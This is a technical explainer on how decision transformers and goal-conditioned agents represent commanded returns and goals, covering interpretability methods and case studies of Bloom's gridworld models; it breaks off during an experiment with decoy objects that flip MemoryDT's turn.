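# How decision transformers and goal-conditioned agents represent their goals and target returns

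## Targets, policies and the methods for looking inside them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to obtain more of a numerical reward. Most such agents have one fixed objective, which shapes the network's parameters during training but is not part of the network's input. Decision transformers and goal-conditioned agents also receive a target as input, along with their observations. A decision transformer's target is the total reward that the user wants it to collect, and a goal-conditioned agent's target is a description of the state that the user wants it to bring about. The user can change the target from one run to the next without retraining the network.

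How such a network uses its target to choose an action has to be established separately for each network. The network may use the target to compute how to reach the outcome, or merely to select one of several patterns of behaviour learned in training. These two uses can produce identical behaviour on familiar tasks but differ when conditions change, so researchers need measurements inside the network to tell them apart beforehand.

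### Returns and goals as inputs

A small corridor illustrates the terms. It is a ring of eight cells, numbered 0 to 7, with a wall between cells 3 and 4. The state is the agent's cell and anything else that affects what happens next, here the position of the wall. The two actions are a step clockwise (0 to 1) and a step anticlockwise (0 to 7). Each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal cell. The return is the sum of the rewards, so a direct walk from cell 0 to goal 3 has a return of −3. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A state's expected return, also called its value, is the average return from that state under a given policy.

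Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, recast reinforcement learning as sequence prediction, the task for which engineers train language models. They took recorded episodes, known as trajectories, and wrote each step as three tokens, the units that a transformer processes:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here s is a state, a is an action, and R̂ₜ is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the episode. The direct walk to cell 3 becomes the sequence −3, cell 0, clockwise; −2, cell 1, clockwise; −1, cell 2, clockwise. During training the network receives the most recent K steps, up to 3K tokens, and learns to predict the recorded action at each state token. This objective does not favour high returns. A wandering walk with a return of −9 is as good a training example as the direct one because it is labelled with its own returns-to-go.

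At run time there is no finished episode from which to compute the return-to-go, so the user supplies the first value, called the commanded return. The network receives it with the first state and outputs an action, and the environment produces a reward and a new state. The program then subtracts the reward from the commanded return, appends the result and the new state to the sequence, and calls the network again. For example, if the commanded return is −3 at cell 0 and the agent takes one clockwise step for a reward of −1, the next return-to-go is −3 − (−1) = −2, which matches the two remaining steps.

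The subtraction does not check whether the remaining return is feasible. Suppose that the agent first strays to cell 7. The return-to-go again becomes −2, although the goal is now four steps away. After the agent walks back through cell 0 to cell 1, the token is 0, a value that could not have occurred before the end of any training episode. Chen and colleagues found commanded and achieved returns "highly correlated" on their tasks, so the commanded return clearly has an effect, but many mechanisms could produce such a correlation.

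The command has no special form in the model's input. In the discussion of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent Simulator*, a study of a small decision transformer, the author called the return-to-go "just another token in the input", but added that it predicts actions unusually well because it comes from a record of how the episode turned out.

A goal-conditioned policy takes a state s and a goal g and outputs an action, π(s, g). The goal may be a complete state or only some property of one, such as the position of a box. Such a policy is hard to train by trial and error because an agent that never reaches its goal receives −1 at every step and has nothing to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by relabelling goals. If an agent sets out for cell 3 and ends up in cell 6, the algorithm stores the episode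 twice, once with the original goal and once with cell 6 as the goal, and recomputes the rewards for the second copy. This is valid because the goal affects the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them. In a test task where the agent had to turn one string of bits into another by flipping single bits, a standard algorithm could handle strings of up to 13 bits, and the same algorithm with relabelling could handle up to 50.

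Goal-conditioned agents usually learn both a policy and a value for each combination of state, action and goal. Some designs compute this value from two vectors, one for the state and one for the goal.

In both decision transformers and goal relabelling, the label describes an outcome that the recorded actions produced. A network can learn from these labels which actions tend to accompany which outcomes, but the training data alone do not determine whether it also learns to represent the steps in between.

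### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first converts each token into an embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers or more. That vector is the initial content of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the stream after layer ℓ as the embedding plus everything that the layers have contributed so far. With a normalisation step left out for simplicity:

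hₗ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attnₗ + MLPₗ)

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it computes a query, a key and a value, all linear functions of the residual stream. It scores the query at one position against the keys at the positions available to it by taking dot products, then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to sum the values, applies another linear map, and adds the result to the stream at the query's position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It applies a linear map, a nonlinear function and a second linear map, which lets it form combinations such as "low return commanded and wall ahead".

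After the last layer, the network converts the stream into logits, one score per action, which determine the action probabilities. A decision transformer produces its action at the position of the state token, but the command is at the position of a return token. The command can therefore affect the action only if some attention head carries information from one position to the other, so researchers can start by looking for such heads. Many goal-conditioned agents are not transformers (Andrychowicz and colleagues used plain MLPs), but the methods below require little more than activations, the intermediate numbers that every network computes.

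### Probing, ablation, patching and editing

A linear probe is a small model of the form ŷ = Wh + b. The researcher records activations h on many inputs, labels each input with a quantity of interest, such as the distance to the goal, and fits W and b to predict it. Good predictions on new inputs show that the quantity is linearly readable from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that a representation may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation can access. They also recommend comparing the probe with baseline probes fitted to randomly assigned labels and to random representations. A more flexible probe is more likely to compute the quantity itself.

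Ablation removes a component's contribution and records what happens to behaviour. The simplest version sets the output to zero. Another replaces it with its average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, regard as slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Researchers can also remove a single direction. In a technique called amnesic probing they take the direction w that a probe has found and subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

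h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Ablation is a blunt instrument, because a component may carry several kinds of information and all of them disappear together. Activation patching is more selective. As Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it, the method takes three runs. The clean run uses one input, and the researcher stores its activations. The corrupted run uses an input that differs in one respect, for instance a command of −9 instead of −3. The patched run repeats the corrupted input but overwrites one component's activation with the stored clean one. The usual measure is the logit difference (LD) between two actions, rescaled to give the restored logit difference:

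restored LD = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit for "clockwise" exceeds the logit for "anticlockwise" by 4 in the clean run, by −1 in the corrupted run and by 3 in the patched run. The restored logit difference is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so this one component carries most of the difference that the command makes. A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Values can also fall outside this range. The ratio is unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ, because the denominator is then close to zero.

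Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. In an AND gate, where the output requires both A and B, restoring A alone does not restore the output, but corrupting A alone breaks it. In an OR gate, where either input is enough, restoring A alone restores the output, but corrupting A alone has no effect.

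A decision transformer's input contains a return token at every step, so the information in these tokens may be redundant. A head that can read the commanded return from any of several tokens will behave normally after one is corrupted. Components can also be redundant. In language models, some heads become active only when others fail, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which these backups made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use the information.

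The choice of corrupted input can also change the result. Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise to the embeddings of key words with replacing those words with similar ones. On a factual recall task, noise made the most important layers stand out two to five times as strongly as replacement did. They suspect that noise pushes a network into conditions that did not occur in training, and they recommend replacement. For a decision transformer, this means replacing one return that occurs in the data with another, consistently at every step in the sequence.

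Researchers can edit a feature directly by moving an activation h along a chosen direction v, which gives h̃ = h + αv, where α sets the strength of the edit. The direction may come from the weights of a probe, or from the difference between average activations under two conditions. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* reports that, in a decision transformer, reversing the sign of the activation along a direction that encoded an instruction often reversed the model's preference between left and right. Such a result is good evidence that the direction influences behaviour, but it does not fully explain how, since an edit may disturb several features at once or act through a route that the unedited network does not use.

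### What may become of a target

Because the target is an input, finding it in early activations proves very little. A probe on the embedding of a return token will recover the commanded return from any network that embeds different returns differently, including one with random weights. The same problem can arise in later layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves the embedding in the sum, so the target may remain readable at its own position through the last layer. Finding it at the state token is somewhat more informative, since an attention head must have moved it there.

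In the weakest case, the target can be decoded but the agent does not use it. An agent whose training episodes all led to cell 3 could ignore its goal input without performing any worse. Researchers can test for this by replacing the target with others from the training range and checking whether the action probabilities change. They need to do this in many different states, because the target may affect the action only where paths fork.

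If the probabilities do change, the network may be using the target for behaviour selection, meaning that the target selects a learned mapping from states to actions without the network computing how to reach the outcome. Joseph observed in *Decision Transformer Interpretability* that one decision transformer can generate "agents of varying quality" depending on the return-to-go, and selection is the simplest explanation for this. If the network is selecting behaviour, patching the component that carries the target will switch the behaviour. Researchers should also find no other quantity about the route, such as the distance to the goal or the next subgoal, that they can alter to change the action while keeping the target fixed.

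Comparison requires more computation than selection because the network must estimate the return attainable from the present state and compare it with the command. For an agent at cell 0, a command of −3 equals the return from a direct walk to cell 3. At cell 7, the same command is 1 higher than the best possible return. The attainable return is not in the input, so a probe that recovers it better than the baselines do is already informative. The decisive test is to edit the network's internal estimate. If the action depends on the gap between the estimate and the command, raising the estimate by 2 should have the same effect as lowering the command by 2. This edit is not possible in a network that only selects, because it has no such estimate.

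A network plans if it computes future states or actions that lead to the target and uses them to select the present action. If it does, a probe on its activations should recover cells the agent has not yet entered better than a probe on the input alone. This wouldn't prove planning, because the network could select its action in some other way and represent its likely future only as a by-product. Proof also requires showing that editing the represented route changes the next step.

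The ring shows why behaviour on the training tasks cannot distinguish selection from planning. A lookup table could store a direction for each of the 56 pairs of present cell and goal cell. A planner could instead receive the position of the wall, search outward from the goal through the open passages and take the first step of the shortest route. With the wall between cells 3 and 4, the two give the same answer for every pair. If the wall is moved between cells 2 and 3, the table still gives "clockwise" for an agent at cell 0 with goal 3, so the agent walks to cell 2 and pushes against the wall. The planner goes anticlockwise and arrives in five steps.

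Moving the wall changes the correct direction for only 14 of the 56 pairs, those that start or end at cell 3. The table still succeeds on the other 42, so its average over all pairs would be 75 percent, which could easily be mistaken for decent generalisation. The researcher therefore has to choose cases where the two mechanisms produce different outputs. The new wall position must also be absent from training, since a larger table could have an entry for every wall position.

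Even then neither outcome is conclusive. A network that plans might fail because it searches an outdated map that training fixed in its weights. A network that doesn't plan might succeed through a rule such as "turn round when blocked", although it would first walk to cell 2, so its opening move would distinguish it from a planner. The stronger test is to leave the wall and the goal where they are, find the activations that encode the next cell on the route, and change them from cell 1 to cell 7. If the agent then sets off anticlockwise, the represented route helps determine its action.

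## A one-layer decision transformer that avoids obstacles

In 2023 Joseph Bloom, working from a project description by Paul Colognese, trained a one-layer decision transformer and traced how the commanded return affected its actions. The network is small enough that the commanded return can reach the action through only three components, and the resulting study, *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, examines each of them.

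### The task and the network

The task, Dynamic Obstacles, comes from Minigrid, a library of small grid worlds. An agent in a walled room has to reach a green goal square, which is always in the same corner, while blue balls move around at random. At each step the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. It sees a window of 7 by 7 squares, with itself in the middle of the bottom row. The Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles*, the official description of the task, gives the reward for reaching the goal as

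1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps)

Hitting a ball gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, and according to Bloom, so does walking into a wall. An agent that runs out of time, usually after 300 steps, receives 0. If 300 is also the maximum in the formula, an agent with a return of 0.90 reached the goal in about 33 steps, and the slowest possible success gives a return of 0.1.

All the reward comes on the last step, so a command of 0.90 stays at 0.90 throughout an episode, even when the agent has already taken too many steps to earn it. The network gets information about elapsed time only from a learned vector for each time step, which it adds to both of its input tokens.

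Bloom collected training data by training an ordinary agent with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common trial-and-error algorithm, and saving the episodes it produced while still learning. These included collisions, timeouts and successes. Bloom then trained decision transformers with zero to two layers, widths of 32 to 128, two or four heads, and contexts of one, three or nine time steps. The model that performed well most reliably had one layer, a width of 128, two heads and a context of one time step. It chooses each action from two tokens, the commanded return and the current view, and has no record of what it saw or did before.

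Chen and colleagues normalise each token's embedding, which rescales the vector according to its own contents. Bloom removed this normalisation throughout the network, along with a nonlinear function applied to the inputs in the original code. Without it, the preference for one action over another is a plain sum of what each part of the network contributes at the state token:

logit(forward) − logit(right) = (u_forward − u_right) · (e_state + e_time + Head 0 + Head 1 + MLP)

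Here e_state and e_time are the embeddings of the view and the time step, and u_forward and u_right are the vectors that convert the residual stream into the two logits. A positive term favours moving forward. The comparison leaves out the left turn, but Bloom considered it a useful summary because the logits for left and right rose and fell together closely. The sum has no term for the embedding of the return, which is at the other token and so affects the logits only through the heads and the MLP.

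### Three behaviours from one number

Bloom ran the trained network for 500 episodes at each of a range of commands. At −1 it failed fairly reliably, at 0 it usually survived until time ran out, and near 1 it usually reached the goal. These outcomes require different reactions to the same objects:

| Does the agent avoid… | Command −1 | Command 0 | Command 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| walls? | yes | yes | yes |
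| obstacles? | no | yes | yes |
| the goal? | yes | yes | no |

The match was poor between these commands, and the curve of achieved against commanded return was S-shaped. Bloom set aside the range between −1 and 0 because no training episode had a return in it. The low positive range is more informative. In the discussion of the study, Bloom agreed that a command of 0.3 produced returns closer to 0.8. This means the agent reached the goal after about 67 steps instead of 233, out of a maximum of 300, so the network had not learned to take a specified time.

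Bloom's explanation was that the randomly moving balls make it hard to arrive at an exact step, and that the training data contained few slow successes. A commenter objected that random delays should average out, so the agent could still be right on average. Bloom accepted that this might hold with unlimited data, but suspected that the penalty for arriving at the wrong time was too small to matter much in training compared with the penalty for succeeding when told to fail, or the reverse.

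Bloom describes what the network learned as a set of "trigrams", rules of the form

(commanded return, property of the view) → action

The property is usually what occupies the square directly ahead, as in the rules "0.90, obstacle ahead, turn" and "−1, goal ahead, turn". The network also had habits that did not fit this form, such as circling the room clockwise. Bloom thought the PPO agent had probably first succeeded by going that way and then filled the training data with clockwise episodes.

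### What happens without each component

Bloom looked for these rules by replacing each component's output with its average and examining the action probabilities in particular situations. Setting the output to zero gave similar results.

With a command of −1 and the goal directly ahead, the intact network gave "forward" a probability of about 0, so the agent avoided the goal. When the agent had come from the top, removing Head 0 raised this probability to 0.48, with the rest divided between right (0.24) and left (0.28), so the agent could now enter the goal. When the agent had come from the left, Head 0 did not suppress "forward" in the same way, but removing the MLP raised its probability from about 0 to 0.88. Head 1 helped the agent avoid obstacles. With a command of 0.90 and a ball ahead, removing this head raised the probability of "forward" from about 0 to 0.90, and the agent walked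 into the ball.

Each removal made the agent move forward where it would otherwise have turned. When there is no wall ahead, the state embedding already favours "forward", and the two heads and the MLP counteract this in particular circumstances. Bloom found that Head 0 did not make the agent enter the goal at positive commands, and that Head 1 did not make it hit obstacles at −1. The collisions at −1 therefore seem to need no obstacle-seeking mechanism, because the agent moves forward by default and nothing stops it at that command.

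Oddly, avoiding the goal depends on different components when the agent approaches from different directions. This is probably because the goal is always in the bottom right corner. An agent coming from the top has a wall on its left as it faces the goal, and an agent coming from the left has a wall on its right, so the network can learn to recognise these two scenes without learning a general concept of the goal. Bloom makes the broader point that fixed walls, a fixed corner and a fixed goal colour gave the model many ways to read its surroundings "beyond the obvious ones".

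The MLP amplified the output of both heads, so removing a head also changed what the MLP added, and the probabilities therefore don't isolate the effect of each head. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of such experiments, Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out that a component's importance becomes ambiguous when its effect depends on other components. Bloom's results show that Head 1 was necessary for avoiding the ball in the situation tested, but not that it was the only component involved.

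### The square ahead

The state embedding does not depend on the command, but it accounts for much of the agent's behaviour. Minigrid describes each square with three integers, for the type of object, its colour and its state (whether a door is open, for instance). The third is always 0 in this task. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* lists the codes. Bloom fed these integers directly into a linear map and then measured how strongly each input pushed towards "forward" over "right". For the square directly ahead, the weight was 0.27 on the object code and −0.742 on the colour code, so its contribution is

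0.27 × object code − 0.742 × colour code

| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Contribution to forward minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 (grey) | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 (blue) | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 (green) | 1.42 |

This part of the embedding strongly discourages walking into walls, mildly encourages entering the goal and has almost no effect on moving into obstacles. A wall's low object code only slightly encourages moving forward, while its grey colour happens to have the highest colour code in the list, which discourages it. The network therefore avoids walls largely because they are grey.

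The codes are arbitrary labels, but a linear map multiplies them as numbers, so an obstacle (code 6) always has three quarters of the effect of a goal (code 8) through the object channel. Training the network to avoid one through this channel also makes it avoid the other, and early versions of the model avoided both. Bloom corrected this by training the network more often on the final steps of episodes. The usual alternative is one-hot encoding, which gives each type of object its own input, set to 1 if the object is present and 0 otherwise, so the network can learn a separate weight for each type.

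Bloom concludes that the integer coding is directly why the model avoids walls much more strongly than obstacles, but it cannot be the whole reason. With a colour weight of −1.2 instead of −0.742, the same formula would have given −0.78 for an obstacle and 0.96 for the goal, so the embedding could have discouraged one and encouraged the other under the same coding. The table of behaviours suggests that the command also matters. The agent avoids walls at every command, so the embedding can handle them without information about the command. Whether the agent should avoid an obstacle depends on the command, and only the heads can bring in that information.

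The sum covers only one of the 49 squares in view. Bloom found many other weights large enough to affect the decision, and the network seemed to use information from much of the window. In the discussion, Bloom reported that repeating the work with a less awkward encoding gave mostly similar results that were a little easier to interpret. The integer coding therefore explains these weights better than it explains the overall behaviour.

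### How the command reaches the action

The return token's initial embedding is the target return multiplied by a learned vector. Bloom measured that vector against the forward-minus-right direction and obtained about 1.13, compared with about −0.16 for right minus left. Each head applies its own linear map to the embedding, so the 1.13 describes the embedding's orientation, not its effect on the action. If a head copied the embedding unchanged to the state token, a target return of 0.90 would add about 1.02 to the preference for "forward" over "right", and a target return of −1 would subtract about 1.13.

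To explain how Head 1 avoids obstacles, Bloom split the attention head into two circuits, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The query-key (QK) circuit determines how much attention each token receives, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head writes as a result. Here the head can attend to only two tokens, the return and the state, so less attention to one means more to the other.

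Suppose the command is 0.90 and a ball moves in front of the agent. In the QK circuit, the square ahead affects the return token's score with weights of −0.244 on the object code and −0.217 on the colour code. An empty square contributes −0.24 and a ball contributes −1.90, so the ball moves attention from the return token to the state token.

The OV circuit determines how this attention affects the action logits. For the square ahead, its weights on the "forward" logit are −0.864 for the object code and 0.168 for the colour code. A ball gives −4.85 and an empty square −0.86, so when a ball is ahead, attending to the state token pushes strongly against moving forward. The head also attends less to the return token, so it passes on less of the forward push that Bloom attributes to a high command. The MLP amplifies the effect enough to outweigh the state embedding's push towards "forward", and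 the agent turns.

This account explains avoidance at 0.90 but not what changes at −1. The linear embedding may explain the change. If the published QK weights are those for a command of 1, their effect is proportional to the command and reverses when the command is negative. At −1, a ball ahead would then draw attention towards the return token and away from the state token, weakening the push against moving forward. At 0, the ball would not shift attention by this route, but the head would still give the state token some weight and so still oppose a collision. This agrees with the table of behaviours, but it is a deduction from the weights that Bloom did not test by patching the attention pattern. It also leaves out the time embedding and the state token's own score.

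The same weights raise a problem for this explanation, because the OV sum for the goal is −6.74, which pushes against moving forward more strongly than the sum for a ball does. Yet at a command of 0.90 the agent enters the goal and avoids the ball. The state embedding favours the goal by 1.42 to 0.14, which may not be enough to make up the difference. The rest presumably comes from other squares in the view, Head 0 or the MLP, but Bloom does not trace how.

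### How strong the case for selection is

The results fit behaviour selection well. The command changes how the agent reacts to an object in front of it, and removing a single component can undo the change. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026), a later analysis of the return token, describes the ideal decision transformer as a family of policies indexed by the commanded return. Bloom's network seems to have learned a coarse version with about three policies and poor control between them.

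Its behaviour at a target return of −1 supports the same conclusion. Walking into the nearest wall would produce that return at once, and walls, unlike balls, do not move, so an agent that worked out how to obtain −1 would have good reason to walk into one. Bloom's agent avoided walls and hit obstacles instead, as one would expect if the target return selected a pattern from the training data. The evidence is not decisive, since a planner trained on data with few wall collisions might not have learned the penalty for them.

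Bloom did not probe for the distance to the goal or the return attainable from the present position, which would indicate a more elaborate mechanism, and left activation patching for future work. The architecture also makes planning unlikely. The heads read only the raw embeddings, and a single MLP follows them, so the network has very few successive steps in which to work out a route and cannot carry a partial plan from one time step to the next. Finding simple rules in such a network is therefore weak evidence about what a deeper one would learn.

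Bloom also chose training settings to make the model easier to interpret. Training continued long after the loss had stopped falling, so that weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that do not help, would favour general rules over memorised cases. Bloom saw some evidence that the model performed well long before it became interpretable, so a network trained only for performance might behave the same way without having components that are as easy to interpret.

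The study calls its analysis a "proof of concept (and practice!)" and not rigorous evidence. Its ablation examples show individual situations rather than averages over many, and its method of adding up contributions could miss counterexamples. Bloom had not expected the behaviours to be so localised, and saw no strong reason to expect the same in larger models. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent Simulator* describes the next model, which had three layers and a task that required memory.

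## A decision transformer that must remember an instruction

The one-layer model chose each action from the current view and the return the user requested. Bloom's next network, MemoryDT, also has to remember an object the agent sees at the start of the episode and go to a matching one at the end. It therefore has two targets, the instruction it observes and the requested return.

Bloom described the network and its behaviour in May 2023 in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*. In October, Bloom and Jay Bailey published *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, which locates the instruction in the network's input embeddings and edits it. The two posts explain the network's handling of the instruction much better than its handling of the target return.

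### Two targets and one turn

This task also comes from Minigrid. The agent starts in a small room beside a key or a ball, which serves as the instruction. A corridor leads to a junction with a key on one side and a ball on the other, and the agent has to go to the one that matches the instruction. According to the Farama Foundation's *Memory*, the official description of the task, the episode ends when the agent reaches either object or runs out of time. The agent gets a reward only for reaching the matching object, and the reward shrinks with the number of steps by the same formula as in the earlier task.

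The quickest route is four steps forward, a turn and another step forward. Bloom and Bailey give the highest possible return as 0.892, which matches the formula for six steps out of a maximum of 50. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses a larger version of the same task. It objects that this reward "confounds task success with completion speed", and also tests a version that gives a reward of 1 for any success. MemoryDT learned to distinguish success from failure but, like the one-layer model, did not learn how the return depends on time.

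Only two things vary between episodes: the instruction, and which object is on which side of the junction. Together with the command, they determine the turn:

| Instruction | Object on the left | Object on the right | Turn at a high command | Turn at a command of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | Ball | Left | Right |
| Key | Ball | Key | Right | Left |
| Ball | Ball | Key | Left | Right |
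| Ball | Key | Ball | Right | Left |

Bloom and Bailey describe the correct turn as A XOR B. XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Let A mean that the instruction is a key, and B that the ball is on the left. The agent should then turn left if exactly one of A and B is true, so changing either one always changes the correct turn. A command of 0 reverses the answer, so the command is a third input to the same kind of rule.

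No weighted sum of A and B can produce this rule. Suppose the network turned left whenever the score wA + vB + c was positive. The two left-turn scores and the two right-turn scores would both add up to w + v + 2c. This is impossible, because the left-turn total would have to be positive and the right-turn total could not be. The network therefore needs a nonlinear step, in an attention head or an MLP, to combine the instruction with the layout. The agent's first view shows both, but the embedding of a view is a plain sum, so it cannot already contain the answer.

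The full rule has only eight cases, which a small lookup table could store. Correct turns are therefore not evidence that the network plans.

### The network and its training data

To generate training data, Bloom first used PPO to train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, until it solved the task reliably. Bloom then recorded 24,000 episodes, a third of them at temperature 1 and two thirds at temperature 5. The agent's logits are divided by the temperature before being converted to probabilities. If one action's logit exceeds another's by 5, the agent is about 148 times as likely to choose it at temperature 1, but only 2.7 times as likely at temperature 5. The agent made many mistakes at the higher temperature, and in some episodes it recovered from one.

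It also produced many pointless actions. Minigrid offers seven actions, but only "left", "right" and "forward" are useful here. PPO gives a small bonus for varied behaviour, and the recurrent network had learned to collect it by occasionally choosing an action that barely reduced its reward. At temperature 5, the network chose such actions often enough that many ended up in the training data.

MemoryDT has three layers, a 256-dimensional residual stream, eight heads per layer and more than a million parameters. Its context holds 26 tokens: nine returns, nine views and the eight actions between them. At the junction the instruction is out of sight, so the network has to retrieve it from the first view, four steps back. Bloom replaced the integer codes that had complicated the one-layer model with a learned vector for each object, colour and door state at each of the 49 squares in view. The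 network adds up the vectors for whatever is present.

The commanded return enters as before and again stays constant throughout the episode, so the context fills with copies of it. Bloom considered this repetition a drawback for analysis. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues that feeding in the whole sequence of returns is redundant in the standard design too.

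### A routine with one decision

Bloom built an app that displays the network's action probabilities while a user moves the agent from the keyboard, to show what the network would do in situations it normally avoids. When no user is steering, MemoryDT follows a set routine with high confidence. It walks to the end of the corridor, turns towards one object and goes to it. It chooses the matching object when the command is 0.90 and the other object when the command is 0.

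The turn is the only real decision on this route. When the user turned the agent the wrong way, the network still favoured going forward, with one exception described below. The first view was still in its context, so it had the information needed to detect the mistake. An agent that chose each step to get as close as possible to the commanded return would have turned back, because a slightly late success still earns most of the reward. MemoryDT behaved more as if facing an object were enough to trigger a step forward. The few recoveries in its training data had apparently not trained it to turn back.

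The exception occurs when the instruction is a key, the key is on the left and the command is about 0.9. The correct turn is left, but the network gives no action a clearly higher probability than the others. If the agent takes the most probable action each time, it turns right twice and faces back down the corridor with the instruction in view. It then turns right once more and goes to the key. Three right turns leave it facing the same way as one left turn but take two more steps. Bloom calls this behavior the "look back".

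With the same layout and a command of 0, the network assigned an 88 percent probability to turning right, towards the ball. Bloom inferred that the network has information about which object is wrong, even though its choice is less decisive at the high command.

Imitation is a simpler explanation than planning for why the transformer would look back for a forgotten instruction, because the recurrent network that produced the training data also had to remember the instruction and may have looked back too. Bloom listed a direct comparison of the two networks' preferences as future work.

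### The return as evidence about the agent

A command of 0 also made the network's predictions less certain in general, especially once the agent had left the routine. The network then gave some probability to actions such as "done" and "drop", which it never did at 0.90. The agent can get a return of 0 without any of this, by walking to the wrong object.

Bloom's explanation is that the return helps the network identify which agent it is imitating. The training episodes came from, in effect, two agents, a careful one at temperature 1 and an erratic one at temperature 5. Suppose, for illustration, that the careful agent succeeded in 95 percent of its 8,000 episodes and the erratic one in 30 percent of its 16,000. The careful agent would have 400 failures and the erratic one 11,200, so 97 percent of episodes with a return of 0 would come from the erratic agent. The careful agent would have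 7,600 successes and the erratic one 4,800, so a high return would be much weaker evidence for the careful agent. Bloom calls this imperfect information "leakage".

The agent's past actions also provide evidence. When the user pushed the agent off its usual path, the network seemed to start imitating the resulting erratic behavior. Bloom also saw action tokens attending to earlier action tokens, and suspected this might help the network identify which agent had produced the episode.

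A network that predicted the recorded actions perfectly would weigh the possible agents as follows:

P(action | history, return) = Σₖ P(agent k | history, return) × P(action | history, return, agent k)

The return appears in both factors, as evidence about which agent is acting in the first and about what that agent did in the second. The first factor can explain the spread-out preferences and the stray actions, but not the turn at the junction, because an agent that turned almost at random would not choose the wrong object 88 percent of the time. The second factor can explain the turn, because wrong turns are disproportionately common in episodes that ended without reward, even when the agent was erratic.

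*Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* similarly describes the network as taking actions consistent with "the reference class of other agents that got this reward" when the commanded return is high. On this reading, the commanded return describes the episode the network is completing, and the network doesn't need an internal objective of obtaining that return.

Neither post tests the idea inside the network. A direct test would train a probe to distinguish the two temperatures, then edit the network's activations along the probe's direction and check whether the action probabilities spread out while the preferred turn stayed the same. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, ran a comparable test on transformers trained to predict the text of human chess games without the players' ratings. A linear probe on the larger network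 distinguished strong players from weak ones with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe on a network with random weights.

Karvonen then subtracted the network's average activation in games between weak players from its average in games between strong ones, and added the difference to its activations during play. This had little effect in ordinary games, but in games that began with 20 random moves, it raised the network's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. The probe classified 99.4 percent of these games as played by weak players, so Karvonen suggested that the network had been predicting bad moves because the opening looked like bad play. Bloom saw something similar when the user pushed MemoryDT off its routine, so the explanation is plausible for MemoryDT. But the chess networks had no commanded return,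 so the result does not show what the return token contributes.

### Finding the instruction

At the start of the episode, the instruction is directly to the agent's left. If the agent turns early, the instruction appears elsewhere in the view, and if the agent looks back from the junction, it appears four squares ahead and one to the right. Every object has a separate vector for each position, so the network could have learned to represent these sightings as unrelated. Bloom and Bailey looked for signs that the network had learned what the sightings have in common.

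They first compared the directions of the vectors for keys and balls at all positions and grouped the similar ones. Several groups had an obvious meaning, such as keys at the positions where an instruction can appear. A key and a ball at the same position often had vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions, which makes sense because the two cannot occupy the same square.

Bloom and Bailey then took the key and ball vectors from four of the instruction positions and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first two directions explained 85.12 percent of the variance. The first separated keys from balls regardless of position, so they took it as the network's "instruction feature". The second was harder to interpret, but seemed partly to distinguish an instruction seen from the start from one seen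 when looking back.

For the objects at the junction, two directions again explained most of the variance (83.69 percent), but one described the layout as seen from the start and the other as seen from the end of the corridor. The network had therefore learned a fairly general representation of the instruction but a separate representation of the layout for each viewpoint.

The 85 percent is less impressive than it sounds because it describes a handful of vectors that Bloom and Bailey chose for looking related. An earlier PCA without this selection was not informative. The vectors also belong to the input embedding, so only an intervention can show whether the later layers use the shared direction.

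### Fooling the network with decoys

Because the network adds up the vectors of everything in view, the shared direction suggested that decoy objects at other instruction positions could override the real instruction. Suppose a key at any instruction position contributes +1 to the feature and a ball contributes −1. If the real instruction is a key, adding a ball at another of these positions brings the total to 0, and adding a second ball brings it to −1, the same as a real ball instruction. Two decoy balls should then reverse the turn even though the key is still in its place.

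Bloom and Bailey tried this in eight situations, covering both instructions, both layouts and commands of 0 and 0.892. In each, the agent had walked up the corridor and was about to turn. They edited only the first view, adding the vectors for one or both decoys, and measured the restored logit difference between left and right. A score of 1 means the edit changed this difference as much as replacing the real instruction with the other object would, and in the same direction.

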